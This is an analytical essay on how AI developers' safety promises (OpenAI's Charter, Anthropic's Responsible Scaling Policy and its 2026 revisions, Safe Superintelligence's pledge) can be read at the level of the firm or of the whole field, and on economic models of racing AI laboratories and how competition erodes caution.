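Amodei argued in September 2026 that the value of extra time depends on which models exist. He thinks the pause people called for in 2023 made little sense because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with it. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for alignment risks was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models offer almost endless insight into how AI goes wrong. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers use it for alignment.

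Amodei's argument is a good one for research that needs capable models. A pause in 2023 would probably have delayed today's models too, so researchers wouldn't have had any longer to study them before the next ones arrived. But it would have given theorists and governments an extra year. On Soares's view, that year was valuable because theory takes so long, and he expected only a handful of years to remain after the first rudimentary AGI. Amodei's argument also suits a company that spent those years building frontier models, although that doesn't make it wrong.

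Bostrom builds a similar idea into his model of when to launch superintelligence. In the model, safety improves at a moderate rate until AGI is available. Once researchers have the system to work on, they make very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for perhaps another year, then slow down as they run out of easier problems. These rates are assumptions, and they are one reason his model can favour hurrying to AGI and then pausing.

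Even when safety research needs a more capable model, getting that model sooner doesn't by itself improve the time margin. Suppose a model good enough to study arrives in year four, the dangerous capability arrives in year seven, and two and a half years of safety work can't begin without the model. Safety is ready in year six and a half, six months before the danger. If developers halve the whole schedule, the model arrives in year two and the danger in year three and a half, so safety is a year late. If they hurry only until they have the model and then take the original three years, the margin is six months again, but any research that didn't need the model has lost two years.

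In Bostrom's model, the benefit of hurrying is a shorter total wait for superintelligence, during which people die of causes it might have prevented. Someone who cared only about the time margin would hurry at the start only if that made a longer slowdown possible later.

How long a slowdown stays worthwhile depends on how quickly safety improves. Bostrom finds that the longest waits are best when progress is moderate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. Carlsmith puts a person's average risk of death at 0.75% a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI at about 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would remove both, another year of delay is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by at least a rough threshold of 0.1 to 1 percentage points. He thinks this would be easy to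 achieve for at least a few years if every developer slowed down. One company slowing down alone would gain the field far less time.

### What the time margin means for the two readings

On the firm-level reading, a company's share of effort, ratio of results and growth rates don't show when its safety work will be ready. A company could truthfully report that its safety work had sped up by 50% and its capability work by 40%, even if the safety work would be finished a year late. The adequacy version includes a deadline, but only for the company's own models, so the company can meet it while a rival releases an equally capable model without protections.

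On the field-level reading, a developer changes the time margin by the number of years it brings safety forward minus the number of years it brings the capability forward. The lab that brings the capability forward from year seven to year five has to bring safety forward by two years to leave the margin unchanged. If a six-year sequence keeps the lab from bringing safety forward at all, its additional safety work doesn't change the margin, and its capability work reduces the margin by two years.

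The same amount of safety work can therefore have a large effect or none. A hundred researchers who speed up divisible work don't bring forward the date when safety is ready if everyone is waiting for the end of a long sequence of steps. Three people who begin that sequence two years earlier than anyone else would have may bring the date forward by two years. The effect of displacement also depends on the kind of work. If others would have done a piece of divisible work two years later, the delay does no harm provided they still finish in time. But the same delay to the first step of the longest sequence pushes back every later step, and so the date when safety is ready.

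Each dangerous capability also has its own margin, since protections that are enough for one model may be too weak for the next. Carlsmith therefore wants restraint to work as a check at each new level of capability, instead of a single pause in which researchers solve the problem for good. A developer could leave plenty of time to prepare for models that help with cyberattacks and still leave too little for models that can automate AI research.

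## What developers have said, and which reading their words need

Developers promise to accelerate safety, to keep it ahead of capabilities, or to stop if it falls behind. They rarely specify a ratio or a time margin, and they often don't say whose safety and whose capabilities they mean. Readers therefore have to choose a reading before they can check a promise. The wording or the stated reason usually shows which reading fits, though different promises from Anthropic have needed different readings.

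### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a non-profit laboratory. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left too little time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

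This promise needs the field-level reading. Abandoning its project would not improve OpenAI's own balance of safety and capability work, but the leading project would have one fewer competitor and could take more time. OpenAI also argued in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities to influence how AGI affects society, because policy work and safety advocacy wouldn't be enough. This argument is also about the whole field, but it favours building until the promise to help a rival takes effect.

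OpenAI named no outside party to judge whether a rival shares its values or is close to success. It has not stood aside for Anthropic or Google, which now compete with it at the frontier and also present themselves as careful.

OpenAI's 2023 statement that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase is harder to interpret, because OpenAI didn't say whose progress it meant. OpenAI could raise the ratio for its own research by itself, but the ratio for the whole field could fall because of what its rivals did, even if OpenAI doubled its own safety work.

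### What Anthropic wrote in 2023

In *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), Anthropic listed several lines of safety research and said a key goal was to "differentially accelerate this safety work". The word "differentially" echoes Bostrom's principle, but the sentence doesn't mention what safety work should outpace. Anthropic's policy of generally not publishing its capability research, so as not to speed up progress, makes the aim clearer. That policy doesn't change the company's own balance of safety and capability work, and only makes sense as a way to limit the research's effect on other developers.

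Anthropic gave a similar reason for holding back its first Claude model. It trained the model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to release Claude once the best public models had narrowed the gap, when a release would give rivals less to catch up with. On the firm-level reading, the delay changed little because the capability work was already done in 2022.

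In the same document, Anthropic sets out a plan to meet safety standards before developing models beyond a certain capability threshold. This is a firm-level promise, because Anthropic could keep or break it regardless of what other companies were doing.

Anthropic also considered the possibility that AI safety is essentially unsolvable. In that case, it wrote, its role would be to collect evidence and sound the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. It said it should act as if this might be true until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. An alarm works only if other people respond, so Anthropic's own record can't show that it has achieved this aim either.

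### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Anthropic's 2023 statement contains no promise to avoid advancing the frontier of capabilities, although many people who follow AI safety believed the company had made one. Anthropic wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It also wrote that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on models far behind the frontier, and it called the choice between these risks a balancing act.

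The stronger version rests on private conversations. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled getting the impression from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but release only second-best ones and wait for somebody else to move first. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly had the same impression. Some Anthropic employees later said that this had been a priority at the time but never an explicit commitment.

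Such a policy would concern a developer's effect on the whole field, because its purpose is to avoid provoking rivals. The first two generations of Claude were consistent with it, since Claude 2 was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as an advance on the frontier. By April 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was describing Claude Opus 4.6 and the coding tool Claude Code as very clearly the frontier, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

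If Amodei did make the promise, Claude 3 broke it. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, one of Anthropic's most persistent critics, conceding that most of the evidence is private and looks ambiguous from outside. There is better evidence that people relied on the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, said that talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more than the company's scaling policy in recruiting people worried about safety. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should have known people were making major decisions on this basis, and he sees no sign that anyone there corrected them. That complaint holds even if nobody at the company used the word "promise".

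### Safe Superintelligence's pledge

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company said on its website it planned to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead".

The word "our" makes this a claim about the company rather than the whole field. "Ahead" compares levels, not growth rates, so the company could keep the pledge in a year when its capabilities grew faster than its safety, provided it started with enough of a lead. Since safety and capability have no common scale, the pledge is most definite when read as a claim that the company's safety is adequate for its capabilities, and "always" requires this to be true at all times. But the company plans a single product, a safe superintelligence, so outsiders may have no model to test until the stakes are at their highest.

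On the field-level reading, the first half of the sentence counts against the second, because a company that advances capabilities as fast as it can may push its competitors to do the same.

### What Anthropic's scaling policy used to promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was for more than two years the most detailed firm-level promise any developer had made. It sorted protections into increasingly strict "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, and required the company to have the matching level in place when a model reached a given capability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. In the first version, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to comply. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment"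 and said the company would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe without protections that kept the risk acceptable.

This was the adequacy version of the firm-level reading, with a stated consequence for failure. It took rivals into account only through an exception, which Anthropic later widened, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer had passed one of the capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world.

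In the 2024 clause, Anthropic reasoned that the risk it added would then be small. If it lowered its protections, it would also admit how high the overall risk was and press the United States government to act. So the policy already included an argument about the whole field, in a footnote, sixteen months before that became Anthropic's main argument.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic explained that its earlier policy had aimed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whether or not other developers did the same. It now wrote that, from society's point of view, "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". It argued that if one developer paused to put protections in place while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful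 one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The new version therefore has two lists. One contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The other contains what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, which it says it can't commit to doing on its own. The second list now includes security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, which used to be one of the company's own promises.

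When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave a mixed account of the policy's first two and a half years. It said the policy had led it to build better filters against dangerous questions about weapons. It also said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had begun to require something similar. The effects on other companies and on lawmakers are safety spillover. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with similar frameworks.

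But the thresholds proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more capable models were available before the studies finished. Governments also moved slowly, and some of the protections for later levels seemed beyond what any single company could achieve. The research organization RAND had described its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as currently impossible.

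Under the old policy, Anthropic was to pause if it couldn't meet the standard, so an unreachable standard doesn't by itself justify dropping the promise. Anthropic needed the argument about the ecosystem to explain why a pause would make things worse.

### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, goes further than his employer. Writing for himself in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says that promising to pause unilaterally was never a good idea and that he wishes the original policy hadn't given such a strong impression of making that promise. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He also doesn't expect a pause to alarm governments into acting while the evidence of danger is ambiguous, and thinks most people would see it as crying wolf.

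Karnofsky also thinks the old rule distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If the company found that a model had crossed one of the later thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, giving up a great deal for what he believes would be little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. This is a serious objection to any firm-level standard that a company applies to itself. It is less clearly an objection to the promise to pause, since an independent judge of the thresholds would have relieved much of that pressure.

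His other argument is about motivation. Staff worked hard to make the models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, because the goal was ambitious and turned out to be achievable. The goals for the later levels were so remote that people could only gamble on unlikely solutions or make small improvements and hope for more time. The new policy replaces them with a published roadmap of goals that Anthropic expects to be able to reach and will grade itself on.

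Williams and Freund reacted badly to the new version at first but came to accept most of it. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and pause, keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, or openly drop the promise and offer more transparency. They preferred the third because they had never thought a pause likely and considered an honest policy better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

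They also identified a change in Anthropic's default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict protections and could relax them if rivals were lax. Under the new one, it starts from weaker protections and will strengthen them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. The two rules could in principle produce the same behaviour, but when nobody knows what rivals are doing, only the old one calls for strict protections.

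Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, which outsiders could check. They also argue that a company which blames a collective problem ought to push harder for regulation. Amodei partly does this in his November 2026 essay, where he proposes a law with required risk assessments, outside evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development.

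### The case against the change

Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had once said it would. Mowshowitz thinks it was better to abandon the commitment openly in advance than to break it quietly later. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable, says Anthropic should never have published it, and agrees that abandoning it was right. They complain that Anthropic gained from a promise and then denied having made one.

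Habryka reports in the comments on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He writes that they said this when he objected that Anthropic was already pushing the frontier, and that they contrasted the written policy with any vague assurances about the frontier. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, had once rebuked a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear, and had quoted the commitment from the policy's second page. Hubinger now replies that he was defending the clarity of the conditions and never said Anthropic wouldn't revise them.

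Karnofsky answers that he always expected large revisions and has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. But Mowshowitz also quotes Drake Thomas, who supports the new version but says that much of the 2023 text, and many employees' statements at the time, made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they proved to be. Thomas calls this poor judgement and includes himself among those responsible.

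The texts support the critics for the first year and are more mixed after that. Someone who took a job at Anthropic in early 2024 because of the promise to pause had good reason to rely on it, since the only exception then was for an extreme emergency. From October 2024, a careful reader could see that the company might set aside its own standards if a rival's were lax. But this was in a footnote, which most people don't read carefully, and Anthropic went on calling the policy a public commitment.

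The broken promise also matters on the field-level reading. Other developers modelled their policies on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that those developers will weaken their own commitments without adding the new reporting. If they do, Anthropic's decision, which it justified by concern for the ecosystem, will have undone some of the spillover it claims as a success.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change to *Time* by describing a scenario in which others are going ahead and Anthropic is "not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem". There would be little reason to stop in that scenario, but it requires both that rivals would have built the same systems at the same time and that Anthropic's work doesn't speed them up. The second condition is hard to reconcile with Amodei's later admission that being ahead accelerates the field.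 Mowshowitz objects to the whole approach on the ground that "reality does not grade on a curve", meaning that a model no worse than its competitors can still be too dangerous.

### The policy after further revisions

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic (2026) added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the division between the company's own plans and its recommendations for the industry, along with three commitments that depend on what competitors do.

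| What Anthropic believes about its competitors | What Anthropic undertakes to do |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed for as long as it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument for its safety | Match or exceed the competitors' protections, and delay until it does |
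| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first two commitments leave a large gap. If a single careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic doesn't have a clear lead and its competitors aren't all careful, so neither commitment requires a delay. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to.

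Both commitments also depend on the definition of "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed and automated research is a plausible cause of much of the increase. In July Anthropic clarified that steady progress wouldn't meet the second condition, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and steady progress may continue without speeding up.

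Anthropic has chosen to compare the speed of progress with its speed in the past, whereas a comparison with and without AI tools would show a large effect. When Anthropic assesses risk, the policy allows it to argue that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models pose anyway. Anthropic has a reason for each choice of baseline, but both make a compulsory delay less likely.

Anthropic has shown voluntary restraint without having promised it. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November. In April, Mowshowitz had said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself.

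### Amodei's comparison with a world without Anthropic

Amodei set out the theory behind the company in the essay that announced this pause. He wrote that by building AI carefully, Anthropic could reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". This is the clearest field-level claim any of these developers has made, because it includes a baseline. The claim is about risk, so a better ratio of safety to capabilities wouldn't be enough to make it true.

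Amodei expects the benefit to come mainly through other people. Competitors can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, they may copy responsible practices that help it recruit, and the public can oversee the industry better if Anthropic shares detailed analyses of the risks. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His argument can therefore hold even if Anthropic doesn't reach some final goal first, as long as these benefits outweigh the harm from Anthropic's own capability work and from the competition it creates. Whether they do is the main question about staying at the frontier.

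Amodei acknowledges many mistakes but thinks Anthropic's record validates its strategy, citing the times it has given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission, which he says has happened often. These sacrifices are good evidence of how the company behaves. They are evidence that the field is better off than it would be without Anthropic only to the extent that they changed what other developers did or kept dangerous capabilities from arriving sooner.

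### Changing readings in the middle of an argument

| Statement | Reading that makes it definite | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018: help a careful rival that nears AGI first | Field-level | Who decides that the rival qualifies |
| Anthropic, 2022, reported only: don't release models beyond the frontier | Field-level | Whether Amodei made a promise |
| OpenAI, 2023: raise the ratio of safety progress to capability progress | Either | Whose progress, and by how much |
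| Anthropic, March 2023: "differentially accelerate" safety, and withhold capability research | Field-level | How much faster, and compared with what |
| Anthropic, 2023–2025: pause if protections are inadequate | Firm-level (adequacy) | How lax rivals must be before the exception applies |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024: safety "always remains ahead" | Firm-level (adequacy) | What standard of protection counts as ahead |
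| Anthropic, 2026: company plans | Firm-level | What happens if it misses its goals |
| Anthropic, 2026: risk to the ecosystem | Field-level | How much risk Anthropic itself adds |
| Amodei, November 2026: less risk than if Anthropic didn't exist | Field-level | Whether building more slowly would reduce risk further |

Ruben Bloom, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalls Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company wouldn't push the frontier. When that no longer held, they pointed to the scaling policy, which the company then changed. The first reassurance was about Anthropic's effect on its rivals, and the second was about its own conduct. The justification for the 2026 change was about the whole field again. Each claim may have been sincere at the time, but Bloom could never test one for long enough to see whether it was true.

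People can also switch between the two readings within a single conversation. Suppose a critic says that a company spends most of its effort on capabilities, and a supporter replies that the field is safer because the company exists. The critic then objects that the company's latest model has made its rivals speed up, and the supporter answers that the company tested the model thoroughly and delayed its release. Both replies may be true, but neither answers the objection it responds to. The first objection is about the company and the reply is about the field, while in the second exchange it is the other way around.

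A company is too hard to refute when its supporters can switch to whichever claim is not under attack. Suppose the firm-level and field-level claims are independent and each has a 60% chance of being true. There is then a 36% chance that both are true and an 84% chance that at least one is. A listener who hears both defences may credit the company with both, although its supporters never have to defend both at once.

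This can happen without anyone intending it. People tend to give the best reply to the latest objection, and at a large company many employees explain the strategy in different ways. Critics do it too. A critic who shows that Anthropic broke its word has made a case about the company, and would need further evidence to show that the world is more dangerous as a result.

Anthropic's current policy contains a partial remedy. If the company relies on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, it must publish a report comparing its capabilities and protections with those of its competitors. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks its contribution to the total is small. A reader could then accept what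 the company says about the absolute risk and reject what it says about its contribution, or the reverse.

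## The argument for building frontier AI in order to make the field safer

Amodei's claim that Anthropic lowers the overall risk from AI depends on an argument that people at several frontier companies use, usually a piece at a time. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI soon, whatever this developer does.
2. Some important safety research needs frontier models.
3. Researchers can get enough access to such models only at a company that builds and sells them.
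4. The developer's safety methods and practices spread to its rivals, and they spread further when it leads.
5. The developer's capability work speeds up the field by less than its safety work helps.

The conclusion is that the field is safer with this developer at the frontier than without it.

The conclusion follows only if every premise is true. If nobody else would build powerful AI soon, the developer is creating the danger it wants to protect people from. If safety researchers could learn what they need from small models, or from other companies' large ones, they could do the same work without adding a competitor. If other companies don't adopt the developer's safety work, only its own models become safer, and a rival's model can still cause a catastrophe. If the developer does more harm by speeding up the field than its safety work does good, the world is worse off even if the other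 premises are true.

A developer would not need the fourth premise if it planned to win the race and then use its AI to protect everyone. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic is doing roughly this by racing to the most capable AI it can control, spending its lead on alignment research, and then going on to superintelligence. Amodei denies that the race to the top means building safe AI before others build unsafe AI, so the five-premise version is closer to what he defends.

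Someone who gave each of the five premises an 80% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would give all five together a 33% chance. That figure is a little too low, because the premises support one another. Even so, a defender can't establish the conclusion by making a good case for only one or two of them.

### Would somebody else build it anyway?

Several companies can already train frontier models, and customers will pay for them. If one company left, the others would gain its customers and many of its staff. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

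This premise depends on how soon a rival would catch up. If the nearest rival is a year behind, a leader that stops gives the world up to a year more, which could be enough to turn a negative time margin into a positive one, while a three-week lead would give it only three weeks. The premise is therefore most plausible for a company with close competitors, which also has little lead to use for safety work.

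The premise may also be true only because developers believe it. Suppose three companies would each stop if they expected the other two to stop. Each expects the others to continue, so all three continue, and each can point to the other two as proof that it was right. Economists have found this pattern in formal models. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its own plan). At intermediate risk, racing and holding back are both equilibria, and the firms' expectations of each other can decide which one occurs. In a related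 model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop.

Some critics think Anthropic's founders helped make the premise true. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that several of them had worked out scaling laws, which predict how much models improve with more data and computing power, and then led the effort to train GPT-3 at OpenAI. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her history of OpenAI that Amodei wanted to scale up the language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, while some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. By Hao's account, DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3. Google's leaders, though, turned down a proposal to pool computing power for one giant model, and changed their minds only when ChatGPT alarmed them. The critics conclude that without this group the field would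 have scaled up language models years later.

That may be too strong. ChatGPT set off the largest rush of investment, and OpenAI released it after Anthropic's founders had left, although it was built on their work. Google already had the transformer and plenty of chips, and someone would probably have tried a bigger model within a few years. The history also bears less directly on Anthropic than it first appears to, since GPT-3 would exist even if Anthropic had never been founded. But it is a reason to be wary when people who want to build something judge that others would have built it anyway.

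In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2026), describes the industry's excuse as the claim that a company can't stop the race but can run it more safely than its competitors. He isn't sure whether that can justify building superintelligence, but he is sure that anyone who builds it for this reason has a greater duty to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to. This seems right even for someone who accepts the premise. If a company says it would prefer slower AI development but does nothing to bring it about, people have reason to doubt that it regrets the race.

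### Does safety research need a company that sells frontier models?

Anthropic gave four reasons in 2023 for doing safety research on large models. The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI and debate (in which AIs argue opposite sides for a judge), work only on large models. Researchers need to know how methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

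These are good reasons to think that some safety research needs capable models, which is all the premise requires, but they are weaker reasons to think it needs the newest one. To learn how a method changes with scale, researchers need models of different sizes, most of which will be well behind the frontier. Constitutional AI worked on models that are now years old. The newest model matters most for studying dangers that appear there first. Anthropic has a fair point that researchers who get access a year late will have a year less to study those dangers.

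The claim that researchers must build and sell models to get access is more doubtful. Researchers compared safety and capability benchmarks across dozens of models without needing to build any of them. An ordinary customer can't see a model's internals or change how a company trains it, but companies can give outsiders more access than that. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts with access like an employee's. He writes that Anthropic has begun working with some, and he also includes them in his proposals for legislation. If such a law passed, researchers could study frontier models closely without running a frontier company, which would weaken one of the reasons for having Anthropic.

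A defender can reply that evaluators mostly look for problems, and someone also has to develop remedies and try them in training. Outsiders also depend on the developer hosting them, which can limit what they see. Even insiders may not get what they need, as OpenAI's superalignment team apparently found when it asked for the computing power it had been promised. Anthropic adds that research isn't enough, because an organization also has to know how to get new safety methods into real systems quickly. This is hard to learn from outside.

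A company can build a model without selling it straight away. Anthropic used its first Claude for research before releasing it. The main reason to sell is that training the next model costs a great deal of money, and needing money changes people. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes from 2023, Matuschak complained that the company's statement hardly discussed incentives. He wrote that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all have large incentives to accelerate, and that a claim that they would resist needed a longer justification than the company had given. The sales that pay for safety research therefore also give the company a reason to hurry, which the argument must account for later.

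### How a race to the top would work

Matuschak also asked why other laboratories would take notice of Anthropic's safety work. Amodei's answer is the race to the top, which works partly through copying and partly through competition. When a company publishes a good safety method, its rivals can copy it instead of having to invent it.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a company loses candidates because of a rival's responsible practice, it becomes more interested in that practice. He says this nearly always happens after a few candidates have explained their choice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to coordinate it, and thinks people underestimate it for that reason. He doesn't deny that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

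Competition for staff is a plausible way for safety practices to spread, but it should spread some more readily than others. Suppose that a practice would cost a rival $30 million a year, and that the rival is losing ten researchers a year to a company that already follows it. If each researcher is worth $5 million a year to the rival, the departures cost it $50 million, and it should adopt the practice. But a practice that delays every model by three months might cost billions in sales, more than the rival is likely to lose through departures. Competition for staff should therefore spread cheap and visible practices, such as publishing a safety policy, but is unlikely to spread delays. And if recruits can't tell a strict policy from a loose one, a rival can attract them with a loose one.

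The effect also depends on recruits continuing to care about safety. If they come to care more about pay or about working on the most capable model, developers competing for them will copy each other on those things instead.

Some people accept this premise but reject the conclusion. CA23, who considers Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed, thinks the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. A safety institute without products would have no customers to win and fewer jobs to offer, so it couldn't exert this kind of pressure.

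### Influence on safety and influence on speed

Amodei concedes a tension between leading on safety and speeding up the field, and it is hard to avoid entirely. A rival that loses researchers to Anthropic may copy its safety policy, but it may also decide that it needs a better model to win them back. Customers who praise a product for being reliable also show that such products can make money.

Suppose a company's influence leads its rivals to do 4 more units of safety work and 100 more units of capability work. If its influence doubled in every respect, the figures would be 8 and 200. The extra influence would make things worse unless one unit of safety work offsets at least 25 units of capability work. A defender of the company therefore needs evidence about how much it speeds up rivals' capability work, as well as evidence that they copy its safety practices. If they do copy those practices,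 we should suspect that they respond to its products too.

A company's influence on safety and its influence on speed needn't grow together, however. Amodei notes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Suppose the company in the example would lose a quarter of its influence on safety but half of its influence on speed by dropping to second place. Its rivals would then do 3 extra units of safety work because of it instead of 4, and 50 extra units of capability work instead of 100. If a unit of safety work offsets 30 units of capability work, leading does more good than harm, but being second does more net good. So all five premises can be true of a company that ought to slow down.

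A developer can also separate safety progress from capability progress by publishing its safety research and withholding its capability research, as Anthropic has generally tried to do. But it can't withhold everything that helps rivals, because they can learn what is possible from a released model even if the company doesn't explain how it trained the model.

Successful safety work may also encourage rivals to move faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of racing laboratories and finds that they respond to faster safety progress by speeding up, which cancels roughly a quarter to a third of the reduction in risk that would occur at a constant pace. This is a reason to discount the benefit of safety spillover, though most of it remains.

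### A model of how racing lowers caution

Competition can make developers less careful as well as faster. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this second effect.

In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the teams' *enmity*. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it is safe, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

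Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e / μ. The cost is that its AI is more dangerous if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, so the expected cost is ε/n. The team stops cutting when the two are equal:

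s = μ / (e × n)

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than that. A larger number of teams lowers safety, because a team that will probably lose has less to fear from its own recklessness.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
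|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Lower enmity always reduces the danger, and halving it in the five-team race lowers the three probabilities to 20%, 44% and 45%.

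When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. If the lead is Δ and the enmity between teams is e, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.8. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.4, which would give it a 40% chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it has an 80% chance of an outcome worth half as much to it. The two options have the same expected value, so the second team has no reason to cut its safety further.

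This supports a point that defenders of frontier companies often make. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker 2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argues that careful companies need a lead to take precautions that slow them down, and that if the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and take more risks. But in the model, a new competitor can also raise the risk. Suppose that enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.8 ahead, so its safety is 0.8. If a new team arrives only 0.2 behind, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises from 20% to 80%, even if the new team never builds anything. CA23 expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month of lead to use for alignment, which is close to the worst position in the model.

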